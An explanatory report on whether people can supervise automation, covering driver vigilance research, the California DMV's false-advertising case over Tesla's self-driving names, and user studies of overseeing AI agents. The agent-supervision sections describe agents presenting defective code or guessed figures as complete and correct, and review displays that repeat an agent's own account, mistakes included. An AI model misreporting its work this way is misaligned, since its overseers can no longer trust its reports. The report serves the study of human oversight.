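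No laboratory has tested people at failure rates as low as those of a good automated system, which might get one task in 10,000 wrong. The closest figures come from a baggage-screening game in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Players spotted 92 per cent of the items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time. The players did far better at 1 per cent than the people watching road clips, so the miss rate depends heavily on the task, but both groups were most likely to miss the rarest targets.

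### Looking away from the road

Drivers look away from the road more when they use partial automation. Gaspar and Carney (2019) recorded ten people driving a Tesla with Autopilot, the company's Level 2 system, and found longer single glances away from the road when it was on. Morando and colleagues (2021) studied 290 occasions when Tesla drivers switched Autopilot off, and found that the drivers looked at the road less before the switch than after it. Glances down or at the centre console for reasons unrelated to driving tended to be the longest, and 22 per cent of them lasted more than two seconds.

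Drivers can become less attentive as they use a system more. In a study published in 2021, Ian Reagan and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety lent cars to 20 people for four weeks. Half of them had a Volvo with Pilot Assist, another Level 2 system. By the end of the month, these drivers were more than twice as likely as at the start to show signs of disengagement while using it, such as handling a phone or taking both hands off the wheel.

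These studies recorded ordinary driving, so the behaviour is real, but their samples were small and few if any of the glances ended in harm. Drivers may also choose when to look away. A three-second glance on an empty motorway is much less dangerous than the same glance in heavy traffic, but both count equally as long glances.

### Looking without acting

A driver can also fail as a supervisor while watching the road. *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, by Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018), all at Volvo Cars, reports three test-track experiments with 106 drivers. Each driver supervised a car that drove itself very reliably for about 30 minutes. Then the vehicle in front moved out of the lane, revealing a stationary car or a garbage bag in the way.

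The test cars' reminders to supervise ked drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Some drivers were also told explicitly about the system's limitations and their own responsibility. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers (28 per cent) crashed into the object while looking at it. Victor and colleagues concluded that these drivers had not understood that they needed to act, because they expected the car to deal with the obstacle. A camera that checks only where a driver is looking would not have detected this problem.

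*Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* reports a simulator experiment in which drivers made their first relevant manoeuvre later in hands-off Level 2 driving than in manual driving, and came closer to a collision. Yet there was no consistent sign that they first looked at the hazards later. The one significant difference in first glances may have been due to chance, according to the paper.

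Some of these failures have causes other than expecting the car to cope. People also overlook plainly visible things without any automation, such as a cyclist at a junction or a typing error in their own work. Wolfe, Kosovicheva and Wolfe (2022), in *Normal blindness*, argue that the ordinary mental processes that usually serve people well are bound to produce these errors. An observer can't tell whether a driver has failed to notice the stationary car or has noticed it and is waiting for the brakes to come on.

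On a test track, researchers can stage the same emergency for every driver and know exactly when each one should have acted. But they can surprise each driver only once, because anyone who has just hit a garbage bag will watch for another. The 28 per cent figure therefore describes a first encounter with an unexpected obstacle after half an hour of smooth driving. It doesn't measure how often supervisors fail on public roads.

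### Evidence that drivers can cope

The best-known counter-evidence is a 2019 study of Autopilot by Lex Fridman and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). They recorded 21 Tesla owners' cars over more than 300,000 miles, about a third of them with Autopilot on, and examined nearly 19,000 occasions when it disengaged. They concluded that the drivers remained "functionally vigilant", meaning they noticed the situations that mattered and responded in time, even if they sometimes looked elsewhere.

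This large record of real driving shows that people can still supervise a Level 2 system after months of using it. But it comes from only 21 cars, whose owners were early adopters and may have known the technology's weaknesses well. The analysis also started from disengagements, so it would have missed any harmless Autopilot mistake that the driver didn't notice.

Most importantly, Autopilot needed its drivers often, with a tricky situation about once every nine miles by the study's count. That rate is closer to that of the frequent hazards in the laboratory than the rare ones, so the MIT and laboratory results may both be right. A driver who has to rescue the car several times on a commute has good reason to keep watching and plenty of practice at taking over. The study can't show whether the same driver would be ready for the first rescue in a year.

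Drivers' own accounts support this. In *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, Tesla drivers described taking over when the car almost drove into a building or accelerated towards a moving train. One driver intervened successfully only because a passenger, who had no duty to watch, pointed out an object in the road. Interviews like these show that people catch some serious failures, but they can't show what share.

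### Supervising AI agents

People who supervise an AI agent often check finished work instead of watching it in progress. They don't have to stay alert for hours, but the agent may present wrong work as complete and correct.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people with at least basic Python programming skills to complete six short tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In another two, it failed the automatic tests, and a comment pointed out the problem. In the last two, it contained a "silent" defect that the tests did not catch. The researchers told everyone beforehand that passing the tests didn't guarantee correct code.

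In one task, the agent had to keep a running total of a customer's charges, but its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Anyone who entered a charge and then an equal refund would have seen a balance other than zero. Rerunning the supplied example might not have revealed the error.

The participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39 per cent. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed one, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

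They had not been idle. In 65 of the 71 cases, they did some checking beyond the required tests. The researchers traced how far it got:

| Stage reached | Cases out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Made some additional check | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Two more participants fixed a defect in other ways, bringing the total to 28. The most common reason for missing a defect was that the checks were too general, such as asking the agent to "check" its own code. But in five cases, proof of the defect was on the screen and the participant did not realize what it meant, much like the drivers who looked at the obstacle and hit it.

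If a supervisor catches 39 per cent of failures, then 500 tasks without an intervention are consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 1.5 per cent, by the same method as before. But the catch rate ranged from 8 per cent on one task to 75 per cent on another, so it can't be assumed to be 39 per cent elsewhere. Two thirds of the tasks contained some defect, and people would probably check less if the agent were nearly always right. On the other hand, one participant said the tasks were low-stakes and that they would have checked more important work more carefully. The tasks were also much shorter than real software projects.

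Programming skill seemed to help. Advanced programmers fixed 57 per cent of the silent defects and beginners 17 per cent, although the groups had only seven and six people. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Someone who delegates to agents every day may be practised at delegating but no better at finding errors.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of an agent that uses a web browser, each with 12 participants who worked for a large technology company. In the first study, participants asked the agent how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave the wrong answer. In six of these, the agent had estimated the youth price because it couldn't find the real one. Only three participants noticed, and none of the three found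 the correct answer.

The researchers then designed a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence for each. In the third study, participants judged four answers with the new display and four with the old one, and half of the answers were wrong. The new display cut the average time to find an error from 271 seconds to 230 but barely changed accuracy, which rose from 73 per cent to 77. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each display, so the small gain came from rejecting fewer correct answers.

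The new display also raised people's average confidence in the wrong answers they accepted, from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks beside completed requirements contributed, because the ticks repeated the agent's own account of its work, including its mistakes. The study had only 12 participants, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but the result is a reason not to judge a display by how reassured its users feel.

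A supervisor can still improve the result. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) tested web pages built to manipulate users, for example through default settings that work against them. In 14 of 16 tasks, participants were less likely to fall for the manipulation when they were supervising an agent. But they also concentrated on the path the agent had chosen, noticed less of the rest of the page and found supervising mentally demanding.

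None of these experiments followed people using a real agent for months. The researchers could count misses because they knew which answers were wrong. Usage records cover longer periods but seldom show what the user overlooked. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), a study of habituation in AI code review, found that reviewers' behaviour changed, but did not find the decline in their language that the researchers had expected.

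### Do warnings, breaks and feedback help?

Telling people to pay attention mostly doesn't work. Kosovicheva and colleagues warned half of one group that people tend to miss rare hazards and told them to look out for these, but this made no significant difference. Explicit instructions also failed to prevent the crashes on Volvo's test track. The older evidence is less clear. Klein and Feltmate write that urging people to be especially attentive had no effect in Mackworth's experiments, while Kosovicheva and colleagues cite Mackworth's 1950 work as a sign that such instructions can sometimes help.

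Breaks have better support. In Mackworth's experiments, a half-hour rest or even a telephone call could reduce or eliminate the decline in vigilance. Klein and Feltmate describe a later experiment in which 30-second interruptions every five minutes markedly reduced it. A company could rotate the people who watch its AI agents to give them breaks. A driver has to stop the car or switch off the assistance to get a break from supervising it, and the hazards would still be rare after the break.

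Feedback can improve or worsen people's ability to spot problems, depending on what they learn from it. Mackworth found that telling people how well they were doing could prevent the decline. In the road-clip experiments, people who were told whether each answer was right or wrong learned that hazards were rare and reported fewer of them. When Kosovicheva and colleagues told people only about the hazards they had missed, those people missed 25.6 per cent of rare hazards, compared with 39.7 per cent in the group with full feedback.

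Frequent practice targets can counteract this learned caution. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways of helping people find rare targets, and only one increased detection, though it also increased false alarms. That method inserted bursts of trials with common targets and feedback between long stretches with rare targets and no feedback. A false alarm may waste a few minutes when someone is checking an agent's report, but it can cause a crash when it makes a driver brake suddenly on a motorway.

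A visible failure may have a similar effect on people who supervise coding agents, but the effect seems to wear off quickly. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects when the previous task had failed openly, and 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. All 11 cases came from six people, so the researchers call the result suggestive.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes planting known errors in an agent's work, partly to check whether the user still catches them. Planting errors would also make them less rare, and the research on bursts suggests that this could improve detection. But none of these studies tested that with AI agents over a long period.

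### Training, second watchers and shared work

Training people to do the underlying work looks more promising than training them to be vigilant. Skilled programmers found more defects, and participants in the same study improved from 28 per cent to 51 per cent between the first and second rounds, though their confidence hardly changed. Their checks were better targeted but no more frequent, and they understood the results better. The improvement could have come from practice, from seeing how their first three solutions performed, or from suspecting that the tasks contained traps.

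A second watcher sometimes helps. Wolfe and colleagues tried having two people search together as one of their seven remedies, and it did not increase detection. But *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* describes a laboratory mammogram task in which pairs missed significantly fewer targets than people working alone. It also cites an experiment in which people did better when each searched for a different type of target. People overseeing an AI agent could divide the work in the same way, with one checking payments and another checking what data leaves the company.

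The same paper reports that letting people correct their last answer reduced misses in another experiment. In Kosovicheva and colleagues' version, people who could do this still missed 34 per cent of rare hazards and 18 per cent of common ones. This remedy suits a reviewer, who can reconsider before approving a payment, much better than a driver, who has a second or two to brake.

People can also take turns with the machine. In another experiment from their 1992 report, Parasuraman and colleagues had people alternate between ten minutes of doing three tasks by hand and ten minutes in which software handled one of them. Automating one task often improved people's performance on the others, at least until they had practised, and their performance did not drop when they returned to manual control. This supports Bainbridge's concern about lost practice, since regular turns at the work seem to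 keep people able to do it.

However, taking turns with the software did not make participants good at supervising it during its turn. The researchers built occasional small deviations into the automated task and afterwards asked participants how many they had noticed. They reported noticing half of the deviations in tracking, 40 per cent in gauge monitoring and a quarter in fuel management.

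## How has driver-assistance marketing confused the two?

On Volvo's test track, some drivers crashed even though they had been explicitly told to supervise the car. Someone who buys a car because of its advertising may not even know that it needs supervision.

In 2020 Liza Dixon, who studies how people interact with automated vehicles, popularised the word *autonowashing*, which she modelled on "greenwashing". She defined it as making unverified or misleading claims that misrepresent how much human supervision a product needs. Because the definition concerns oversight, a carmaker can autonowash without saying anything false about how the car drives, by truthfully advertising how little the driver has to do and leaving buyers to conclude that nobody has to supervise the car.

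### What "no action required" meant

Tesla's website advertised Full Self-Driving Capability, an optional extra, as a system designed to make short and long trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat". The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses carmakers and dealers in the state, later cited this phrase in a case against the company. The California DMV's *Accusation* (2022) lists five dates between May 2021 and July 2022 when Tesla advertised this way. The wording is probably older, since Migliaccio & Rathod's *Class Action Complaint* (2026), which the law firm filed for a Tesla owner in Kentucky, dates almost the same phrase to about 2017 to 2019.

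Taken literally, the phrase describes a trip without driver input, such as steering, braking or pressing a button. Hands-free Level 2 trips often fit this description, but the driver must still watch the road. Because drivers of ordinary cars watch the road so that they can act, it is natural for them to conclude, wrongly, that they don't need to watch when they don't need to act.

The phrase was untrue of the cars Tesla was selling, even as a claim about input. The cars regularly prompted drivers to apply slight force to the steering wheel, and turned off assistance if drivers kept ignoring the prompts. Drivers also had to step in when the system ran into difficulty. The MIT study of Autopilot, Tesla's more basic system, recorded a tricky situation about once every nine miles.

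Other sentences on the website went further. The customer would only have to "get in and tell your car where to go", and on arrival could step out at the entrance while the car searched for a parking space. Somebody who has walked into a shop can't supervise the car while it parks, so this was also a promise that the car would need no oversight.

Tesla had made that promise more openly in October 2016, when it captioned a promotional video with the claim that the person in the driver's seat "is only there for legal reasons", implying that the person had no safety role. Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's director of Autopilot software, testified in 2022 that the company had mapped the video's route in advance and that drivers had taken control during test runs. The video left out those runs, so the car appeared to need no human.

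### The DMV's case against Tesla

The DMV had objected to such language years before it acted. In 2016 it drafted a regulation that would have banned "self-driving" and "autopilot" from advertisements for cars that still needed a driver as backup, according to CleanTechnica's *California DMV Issues Draft Regulation Demanding That Tesla Stop Using Terms “Autopilot”* (2016). The DMV opened an investigation into Tesla's marketing in 2021.

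Accounts of the case give two dates for the formal accusations. The California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025) puts them in November 2023, but CleanTechnica's *Autopilot & Full Self Driving* (2022) was already describing them in August 2022. The documents show that the DMV served its original accusation on 28 July 2022 and filed an amended version in November 2023, as a Bloomberg report in TTNews' *California Set to Suspend Tesla Sales Over Autopilot* mentions. The case went to a hearing under the title of the amended accusation.

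The DMV argued that Tesla, through the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" and the descriptions around them, told customers that the car would operate as an autonomous vehicle, which it could not do. Tesla's website carried a disclaimer that the features "require active driver supervision". The DMV replied in its accusation that a disclaimer contradicting the headline claim is itself misleading and "does not cure the violation".

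Tesla responded in December 2023 that it had used the names since 2014 and 2016 and that the DMV had known about them throughout. Automotive News Europe's *Tesla says California implicitly approved the 'Autopilot' name* (2023) reports that Tesla also said the agency had looked into the names before and taken no action. The Los Angeles Times' *Tesla's response to the DMV's false-advertising allegations* (2023) reports that the company also invoked the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech. The draft regulation of 2016 confirms that the DMV knew about the language, but the agency can hardly have approved wording it was trying to ban.

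In June 2024 an administrative law judge, who hears disputes between state agencies and licence holders, refused to dismiss the California DMV's false-advertising case against Tesla. Claims Journal's *Tesla Must Face Autopilot False Ad Claims by California DMV* (2024) noted that the ruling did not address whether the claims were true. The hearing took place from 21 to 25 July 2025. Tesla's lawyers argued that the DMV had taken the marketing out of context and ignored the company's warnings.

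### The decision

The judge issued a proposed decision on 20 November 2025, and the DMV adopted its findings on 16 December. Electrek's *FSD false advertising case* quotes the decision. The judge held that the use of the word "Autopilot" "follows a long but unlawful tradition" of using ambiguity to mislead customers while keeping some deniability, but did not find the word plainly false. Tesla had argued that no reasonable person would take the name "Full Self-Driving" literally, but the judge called it "actually, unambiguously false and counterfactual".

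The judge wrote that reasonable consumers would probably think a car sold under the Full Self-Driving name could drive safely without the "constant, undivided attention" of a human. The judge called this belief wrong, according to the Daily Dot. Tesla's phrase described driving without human input, but it helped create the belief that the car didn't need constant human oversight. The judge held the company responsible for that belief even though its website also told customers to supervise the car.

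Tesla argued that the phrase described a future product, but the judge rejected this because the sentence was in the present tense. The wording is a little less clear than that, since "designed to be able to" can describe an aim, and SAE's J3016 standard even classifies prototypes by their makers' intended design. But engineers use that classification to plan roles for a finished system. A customer reading a sales page needs to know who has to watch the car that arrives next month, and the wording gives the wrong impression about that car.

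The evidence included surveys of people who had seen Tesla's marketing and then said whether they thought the car could drive itself. After the decision, Tesla complained that "not one single customer came forward to say there's a problem", TTNews reported. Silence from customers is weak evidence that they understood the marketing, because people who wrongly believe they needn't supervise the car have nothing to complain about until it fails. Tesla owners had also been suing the company over its self-driving claims since 2022, though mostly because they had not received the product they paid for.

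Tesla's argument about its warnings is better. heise's *Tesla sues California agency over FSD false advertising ruling* reports the company's position that nobody can buy or use the features without repeatedly being told to supervise them constantly. If so, an attentive owner would know the rule by the first drive. But the advertisement has already influenced the customer by then, and the customer has to decide which of two contradictory statements to believe. "Full Self-Driving" is in large type and describes what the customer is paying for. The warning can look like a formality that lawyers insisted on, especially to anyone who remembers the caption about "legal reasons".

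### What changed afterwards

The judge proposed a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in California. According to Attack of the Fanboy, a games and entertainment site, the judge reasoned that the DMV could not expect Tesla to change the Autopilot name without that threat. The DMV permanently stayed the suspension of the manufacturing licence and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the Autopilot name before suspending the dealer licence.

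Tesla met the deadline. In January 2026 it stopped offering Autopilot as a separate product in the United States and Canada, but it kept Full Self-Driving, whose name suggests greater autonomy. On 14 February it ended the $8,000 one-off purchase of Full Self-Driving and offered it only by subscription, at $99 a month. In *Tesla avoids 30-day California sales suspension after dropping misleading ‘Autopilot’ marketing* (2026), Electrek suspects that the company used the order to move owners to the paid product.

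On 17 February the California DMV announced that Tesla had done enough to avoid suspension. *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) also notes that the company had already changed "Full Self-Driving Capability" to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". The agency accepted that the new name makes clear that a driver must supervise.

On 13 February, Tesla filed a complaint in Los Angeles County Superior Court asking for the decision to be set aside, according to Particle.news' *Tesla Sues California DMV to Overturn 'False Advertiser' Ruling on Autopilot*. Tesla said the order "wrongfully and baselessly" labels it a false advertiser, as quoted by Konnath (2026) in *Tesla Says Calif. DMV 'Baselessly' Called It A False Advertiser*. It also argued that the DMV had not shown that any California consumer was confused. Because Tesla had already changed its marketing, it was contesting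 the finding, which other claimants could cite, rather than the suspension. By late February 2026, the case was pending and the DMV had said it would defend the decision.

Tesla buyers have had less success than the DMV in challenging the company's self-driving claims. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026) reported that in October 2026 a federal appeals court threw out an order that had let buyers in California sue as a class. Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes* reports that the court did so because there was no proof that all the buyers had seen the same statement about the cars' hardware on Tesla's website. The ruling is consistent with the DMV's win, because the court was deciding whether thousands of people could sue together, while the DMV did not have to show who had read what. In the administrative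 judge's words, the state may "act affirmatively to prevent deceptive advertising".

### Is one word in brackets enough?

The name "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" describes a car that does all the driving but that someone must oversee. These two claims are compatible, but buyers have to distinguish input from oversight to see that. To anyone who thinks "self-driving" means the user can stop paying attention, "Supervised" contradicts the rest of the name.

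Smith (2025), in *"Self-Driving" Means Self-Driving*, finds a broad consensus among developers and regulators, including Tesla, that "self-driving" is correct only for a system whose user does not need to pay attention. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, served as an expert witness for the DMV at the July 2025 hearing, according to Stanford CIS's *Elon Musk’s self-driving Tesla lies are finally catching up to him*, so he is not a neutral party. However, the consensus is easy to check in public documents, and J3016's explanatory material makes the same distinction.

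European regulators were harder to satisfy than California's. On 8 October 2026, Tesla changed "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" to "Tesla Assisted Driving" on its European websites. Schock (2026) reports in *Tesla nennt FSD in Europa jetzt „Assisted Driving“* that Steffen Bilger, the German transport minister, had called the old name misleading. According to The News International's *Tesla renames 'full self-driving' to 'assisted driving' in Europe* (2026), regulators objected because the name did not match a system that needs constant supervision. The old name already included "(Supervised)", so the objection was to the words "Full Self-Driving".

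Tesla also wanted regulators' permission to sell the system in more countries, as Moon (2026) points out in *Tesla's Full Self-Driving is now called Assisted Driving in Europe*. At the time, according to Auto Bild's *Warum benennt Tesla den Fahrassistenten um?*, the system was allowed in seven EU countries but not in Germany, and an EU-wide vote was possible in December at the earliest. After Germany secured the name change, it promised to support quick approval across the EU, according to 24matins' *Tesla : un changement de nom pour accélérer l’arrivée de la conduite assistée* (2026). TechRadar's *Tesla's Full Self-Driving is dead in the UK and Europe* reports that the name changed in the UK too.

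The name did not change in the United States, and nobody has confirmed any change to the software in Europe, so drivers on two continents now use versions of one product under names that suggest very different roles for them. The European name is more accurate because the person is still the driver in "assisted driving", as J3016 specifies for Level 2. However, it no longer mentions supervision. Modest features such as lane-keeping also assist the driver, so a buyer might not guess from the name that this system can drive for an hour untouched but needs constant supervision.

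### Rules on wording in other countries

China had already responded to the same problem by restricting the terms used in advertisements. In March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 crashed on a motorway shortly after its driver-assistance system had been in control, and three people died. The following month, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology told car industry representatives not to use terms such as "autonomous driving" and "smart driving" to advertise driver assistance. Tesla had changed the Chinese name of its system to "Intelligent Assisted Driving" a few weeks earlier. California DMV director Steve Gordon may have had that change in mind in December 2025, when he asked Tesla to brand its cars properly "as they've done in other markets".

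The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates two kinds of marketing offence, because a list of banned words is easy to enforce but marketers can invent new ones. Under the first, the government can reserve particular words and symbols for vehicles it has authorised as self-driving, and a business that uses them to promote any other vehicle commits a crime. The second covers any promotion likely to confuse users about whether a vehicle can travel "autonomously" in a safe and legal way, so a company could commit it without using a reserved word, for example by showing a photograph of a driver reading a newspaper.

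Under the Act, a vehicle travels autonomously only if equipment rather than a person controls it and no individual is monitoring the vehicle or its surroundings with a view to immediate intervention. A hands-free Level 2 car on a motorway would not meet this definition, however long it drove without input, because its driver must monitor it. An advertiser who described such a car as needing "no action" from the driver would find it hard to argue that the law had overlooked the difference between acting and watching.

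These offences can't take full effect until regulations are made. In mid-2025 the government consulted on which terms to reserve, including "self-driving" and "driverless", and it planned to bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027. California has a narrower statute, which since 2023 has prohibited makers and dealers from naming or marketing partial automation in a way that would lead a reasonable person to think the car was autonomous. Legislators passed it while the DMV's case was under way.

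General consumer law can also apply to these advertisements, but the results are less certain. In 2020 a Munich court ruled for a German association that polices unfair competition, and ordered Tesla to stop using "Autopilot" and its claims about full self-driving on its German website. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, dismissed the dispute as semantics. CleanTechnica reported in 2022 that another German court had later overturned the ban. Six years after the first ruling, Germany got a less ambitious name by making it a condition of political support.

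Euro NCAP, the European body that awards safety stars to new cars, can't ban anything but can take points away. Its grading of assisted driving, introduced in 2020, gives each car a score out of 100 for how well the system assists (*A*), how well the car keeps the driver engaged (*E*) and how well it copes in an emergency (*B*). The engagement score takes in the system's name and promotional material, as well as driver monitoring and how easily the driver can steer along with the system. The total is

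min(*A*, *E*) + *B*

Euro NCAP adds the lower of a car's assistance and driver engagement scores to its emergency score, so better assistance does not raise the total unless engagement keeps up. In the first round of tests, the Tesla Model 3 scored 87 for assistance, 36 for engagement and 95 for emergencies. Its total was 36 + 95 = 131, which Euro NCAP graded "moderate". If engagement had matched assistance, the total would have been 182, above the 174 scored by the Mercedes GLE, the best car in the group. Euro NCAP criticised the name "Autopilot" as inappropriate, but the name was only one of several reasons for the low engagement score.

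This is a sensible way to grade such systems, because a driver who has to intervene less often is likely to supervise the car less well, for the reasons given in the previous section. The grade's influence depends on buyers looking it up, since it is separate from Euro NCAP's better-known star rating.

### "Hands-free" and other makers' claims

Like Tesla, Mercedes-Benz advertised driver assistance as self-driving. In 2016 it asked in American advertisements for its new E-Class whether the world was ready for a vehicle that could drive itself, but stated in the small print that the car could not. Consumer groups complained to the Federal Trade Commission, which polices advertising in the United States, and Mercedes withdrew the campaign within days.

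Since then, most of Tesla's competitors have settled on the term "hands-free". General Motors uses it for Super Cruise and Ford for BlueCruise, both Level 2 systems for certain roads. One television advertisement for a GMC pickup with Super Cruise showed people at the wheel clapping along to "We Will Rock You" while the truck drove. The claim is true, because on those roads the driver can take both hands off the wheel for long periods while a camera checks where the driver is looking.

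"Hands-free" is a claim about input, and it is more careful than "no action required" because it specifies which part of the body can rest. Drivers can still take it as a claim about oversight, because people associate having their hands on the wheel with being in charge of the car. An advertisement that shows drivers clapping does nothing to separate the two. Some companies add "eyes on", so that the phrase covers both input and oversight. This seems better than adding a qualifier in brackets, because "hands-free" and "eyes on" don't contradict each other.

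### Do names change what drivers believe?

Many people overestimate these systems before they have heard of any particular one. In a 2018 survey for Euro NCAP and Thatcham Research, a British safety organisation funded by insurers, more than half of UK drivers thought they could already buy a car that drives itself. Which? (2019) reported that one in ten respondents worldwide believed they could take a short nap while using assisted driving. The survey did not compare system names, so we can't tell from it where these beliefs came from.

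In a survey published in 2019, Eric Teoh of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety asked 2,005 American drivers about five Level 2 systems, giving the systems' names but not their makers. The names were Autopilot, Super Cruise, Driving Assistant Plus, ProPILOT Assist and Traffic Jam Assist. Forty-eight per cent said it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel while using Autopilot, compared with no more than 33 per cent for any other name. Six per cent thought a nap would be safe with Autopilot, compared with 3 per cent for the others. Autopilot also had the highest percentage for texting, reading and every other activity in the survey.

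With hundreds of answers for each name, a gap of 15 percentage points is too large to be chance. The word alone may not have produced it, because Autopilot was famous and some people were probably recalling news stories or Musk's own statements. Super Cruise was the only one of the five systems that allowed hands-free driving, yet at least two thirds of people did not think it safe to let go of the wheel. The names led drivers to overestimate some systems and underestimate others.

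A later experiment used invented names because Autopilot was already famous. In 2020 the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, an American research charity, introduced 90 people to the same real system under the name "AutonoDrive" or "DriveAssist". The AutonoDrive group heard mainly about what the system could do, and the DriveAssist group about its limits and the driver's responsibility. The AutonoDrive group was more likely to overestimate the system and more comfortable with the idea of doing other things while using it. Because the name and the briefing changed together, the experiment can't separate their effects, but the combination resembles real marketing, in which a bold name usually comes with bold claims.

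### Do names change what drivers do?

These results all concern what people think or expect to do. There is much less evidence about how they behave, and some of it suggests that the name matters less once people own the car. In 2022 the IIHS published another survey, which asked roughly 600 regular users of three systems whether they were comfortable treating their vehicles as fully self-driving.

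| System | Thought hands-off use safe, judging by the name (2019) | Regular users comfortable treating the car as self-driving (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Autopilot | 48% | 42% |
| Super Cruise | 33% or less | 53% |
| ProPILOT Assist | 33% or less | 12% |

The two surveys asked different people different questions, so the columns aren't directly comparable. Still, Super Cruise had sounded less capable than Autopilot to people who knew only the name, yet its owners were the most willing to treat their car as self-driving. Months of hands-free driving, in a car that General Motors advertised for that use, could easily outweigh the impression given by its modest name. People who want to stop driving may also be drawn to cars with hands-free systems.

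Drivers using Volvo's Pilot Assist in the IIHS's four-week study also became less attentive as they got used to the system, even though its name includes "Assist", the word regulators prefer. They presumably remembered the name but paid less attention because they had seen the system work.

Some drivers know they should watch the road and choose not to. In December 2022, German police followed a Tesla on the autobahn for fifteen minutes at about 110 kilometres per hour, using horns and sirens, while the man at the wheel appeared to be asleep. Officers later found a weight of the kind that drivers attach to the steering wheel to imitate a hand. Anyone who fits such a weight knows that the car requires a driver's attention, so a clearer name for the system would not have corrected a misunderstanding.

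A fair test of names would need drivers who use the same system under different names, with a record of where they look and how quickly they respond. Tesla's European renaming comes close. The company could compare how often the cars' cameras triggered inattention warnings before and after the change on 8 October 2026. American drivers, whose system kept its old name, could serve as a comparison group to account for other changes. European customers first got the system in 2026, so they had used it under the old name for a few months at most. That could still be long enough to form habits, so the most informative group would be people who first used the system after the change.

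## What do AI agent products promise, and what do they ask of the user?

Like carmakers, companies that sell AI agents advertise how little the customer has to do. OpenAI and Anthropic promise that an agent will keep working while its user is away, but they don't claim that it needs no oversight. They explain in their terms of service and help articles what the user still has to check.

On 29 September 2026 OpenAI launched dots, personal agents each with its own computer and browser in the cloud. Keverenge (2026) reported in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* that a dot can connect to more than 4,000 apps and keeps working after its user leaves the chat. On 2 December OpenAI extended dots to Plus subscribers worldwide. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes them as assistants that "can take on ongoing responsibilities". For example, a dot might find that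 a television its user bought a few weeks ago is now $300 cheaper, check the shop's price-match policy and start a refund request once the user approves.

The 13 November 2026 version of OpenAI's *Service terms* makes users responsible for whatever a dot does or shares on their behalf, and requires them to provide "oversight appropriate to the task and its potential consequences". These duties date from 30 September, the day after the launch, according to the *Provision record* of ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms.

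The advertisement and the terms are consistent, but a customer who reads only the advertisement won't learn that the terms require users to oversee the dot.

### Four uses side by side

ChatGPT Work, another OpenAI agent, takes on long office tasks such as analysing a budget or preparing a sales meeting. OpenAI announced it on 9 July 2026 in *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work*. It can use a cloud browser, which runs on a remote computer. According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, this browser can continue a task after the user has closed their computer or turned off their phone.

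Anthropic's Claude Code writes and runs software. By default, it originally asked before every command or file change. In March 2026, *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced an alternative, explaining that with those prompts "you can't kick off a large task and walk away". In auto mode, software approves or blocks actions on the user's behalf. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported that auto mode would be the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August. On 22 October, Anthropic added that most of its other Claude apps would follow a week later.

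| Product | What the company advertises | What it tells the user to do | How it supports watching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dots | OpenAI, 2 December 2026: dots "find ways to help before you ask" | OpenAI, 13 November 2026: set clear instructions and limits, and review actions and messages | Dots request approval before sensitive actions |
| Purchases by dots | OpenAI, 2 December 2026: a dot will "save you money" by catching a rise in a bill | OpenAI, 13 November 2026: give purchase guidance, "monitor your accounts" and report errors promptly | In the cloud browser, ChatGPT requests confirmation before a payment |
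| ChatGPT Work | OpenAI, 9 July 2026: projects move forward "even when you're away from your computer or phone" | OpenAI, current help article: "Check the result and its sources before relying on it" | The user can follow progress, confirm important actions and take over the browser |
| Claude Code in auto mode | Anthropic, 7 August 2026: Claude can "work autonomously for longer stretches" | Anthropic, same date: review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure yourself | Software checks risky actions, and approval prompts return after repeated blocks |

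OpenAI's advice on the cloud browser is hard to follow in full. Users may close their computers while ChatGPT works, but they should also stop the task if it opens the wrong site or uses incorrect information. They can do that only if they are following the task. ChatGPT requests confirmation before a booking or payment, which gives an absent user some protection, but only if the software identifies the action as consequential. It may not pause, for example, when it enters the wrong figure in a form.

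Both companies also tell users that they remain in control. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent*, which announced an earlier product, said users were "always in control" because they could interrupt the agent or stop it at any point. That gives users a way to intervene, but it doesn't help them notice when they should.

### Bearing the loss and having to watch

The duties in these documents fall into four kinds, which differ in whether anyone has to be present while the agent works.

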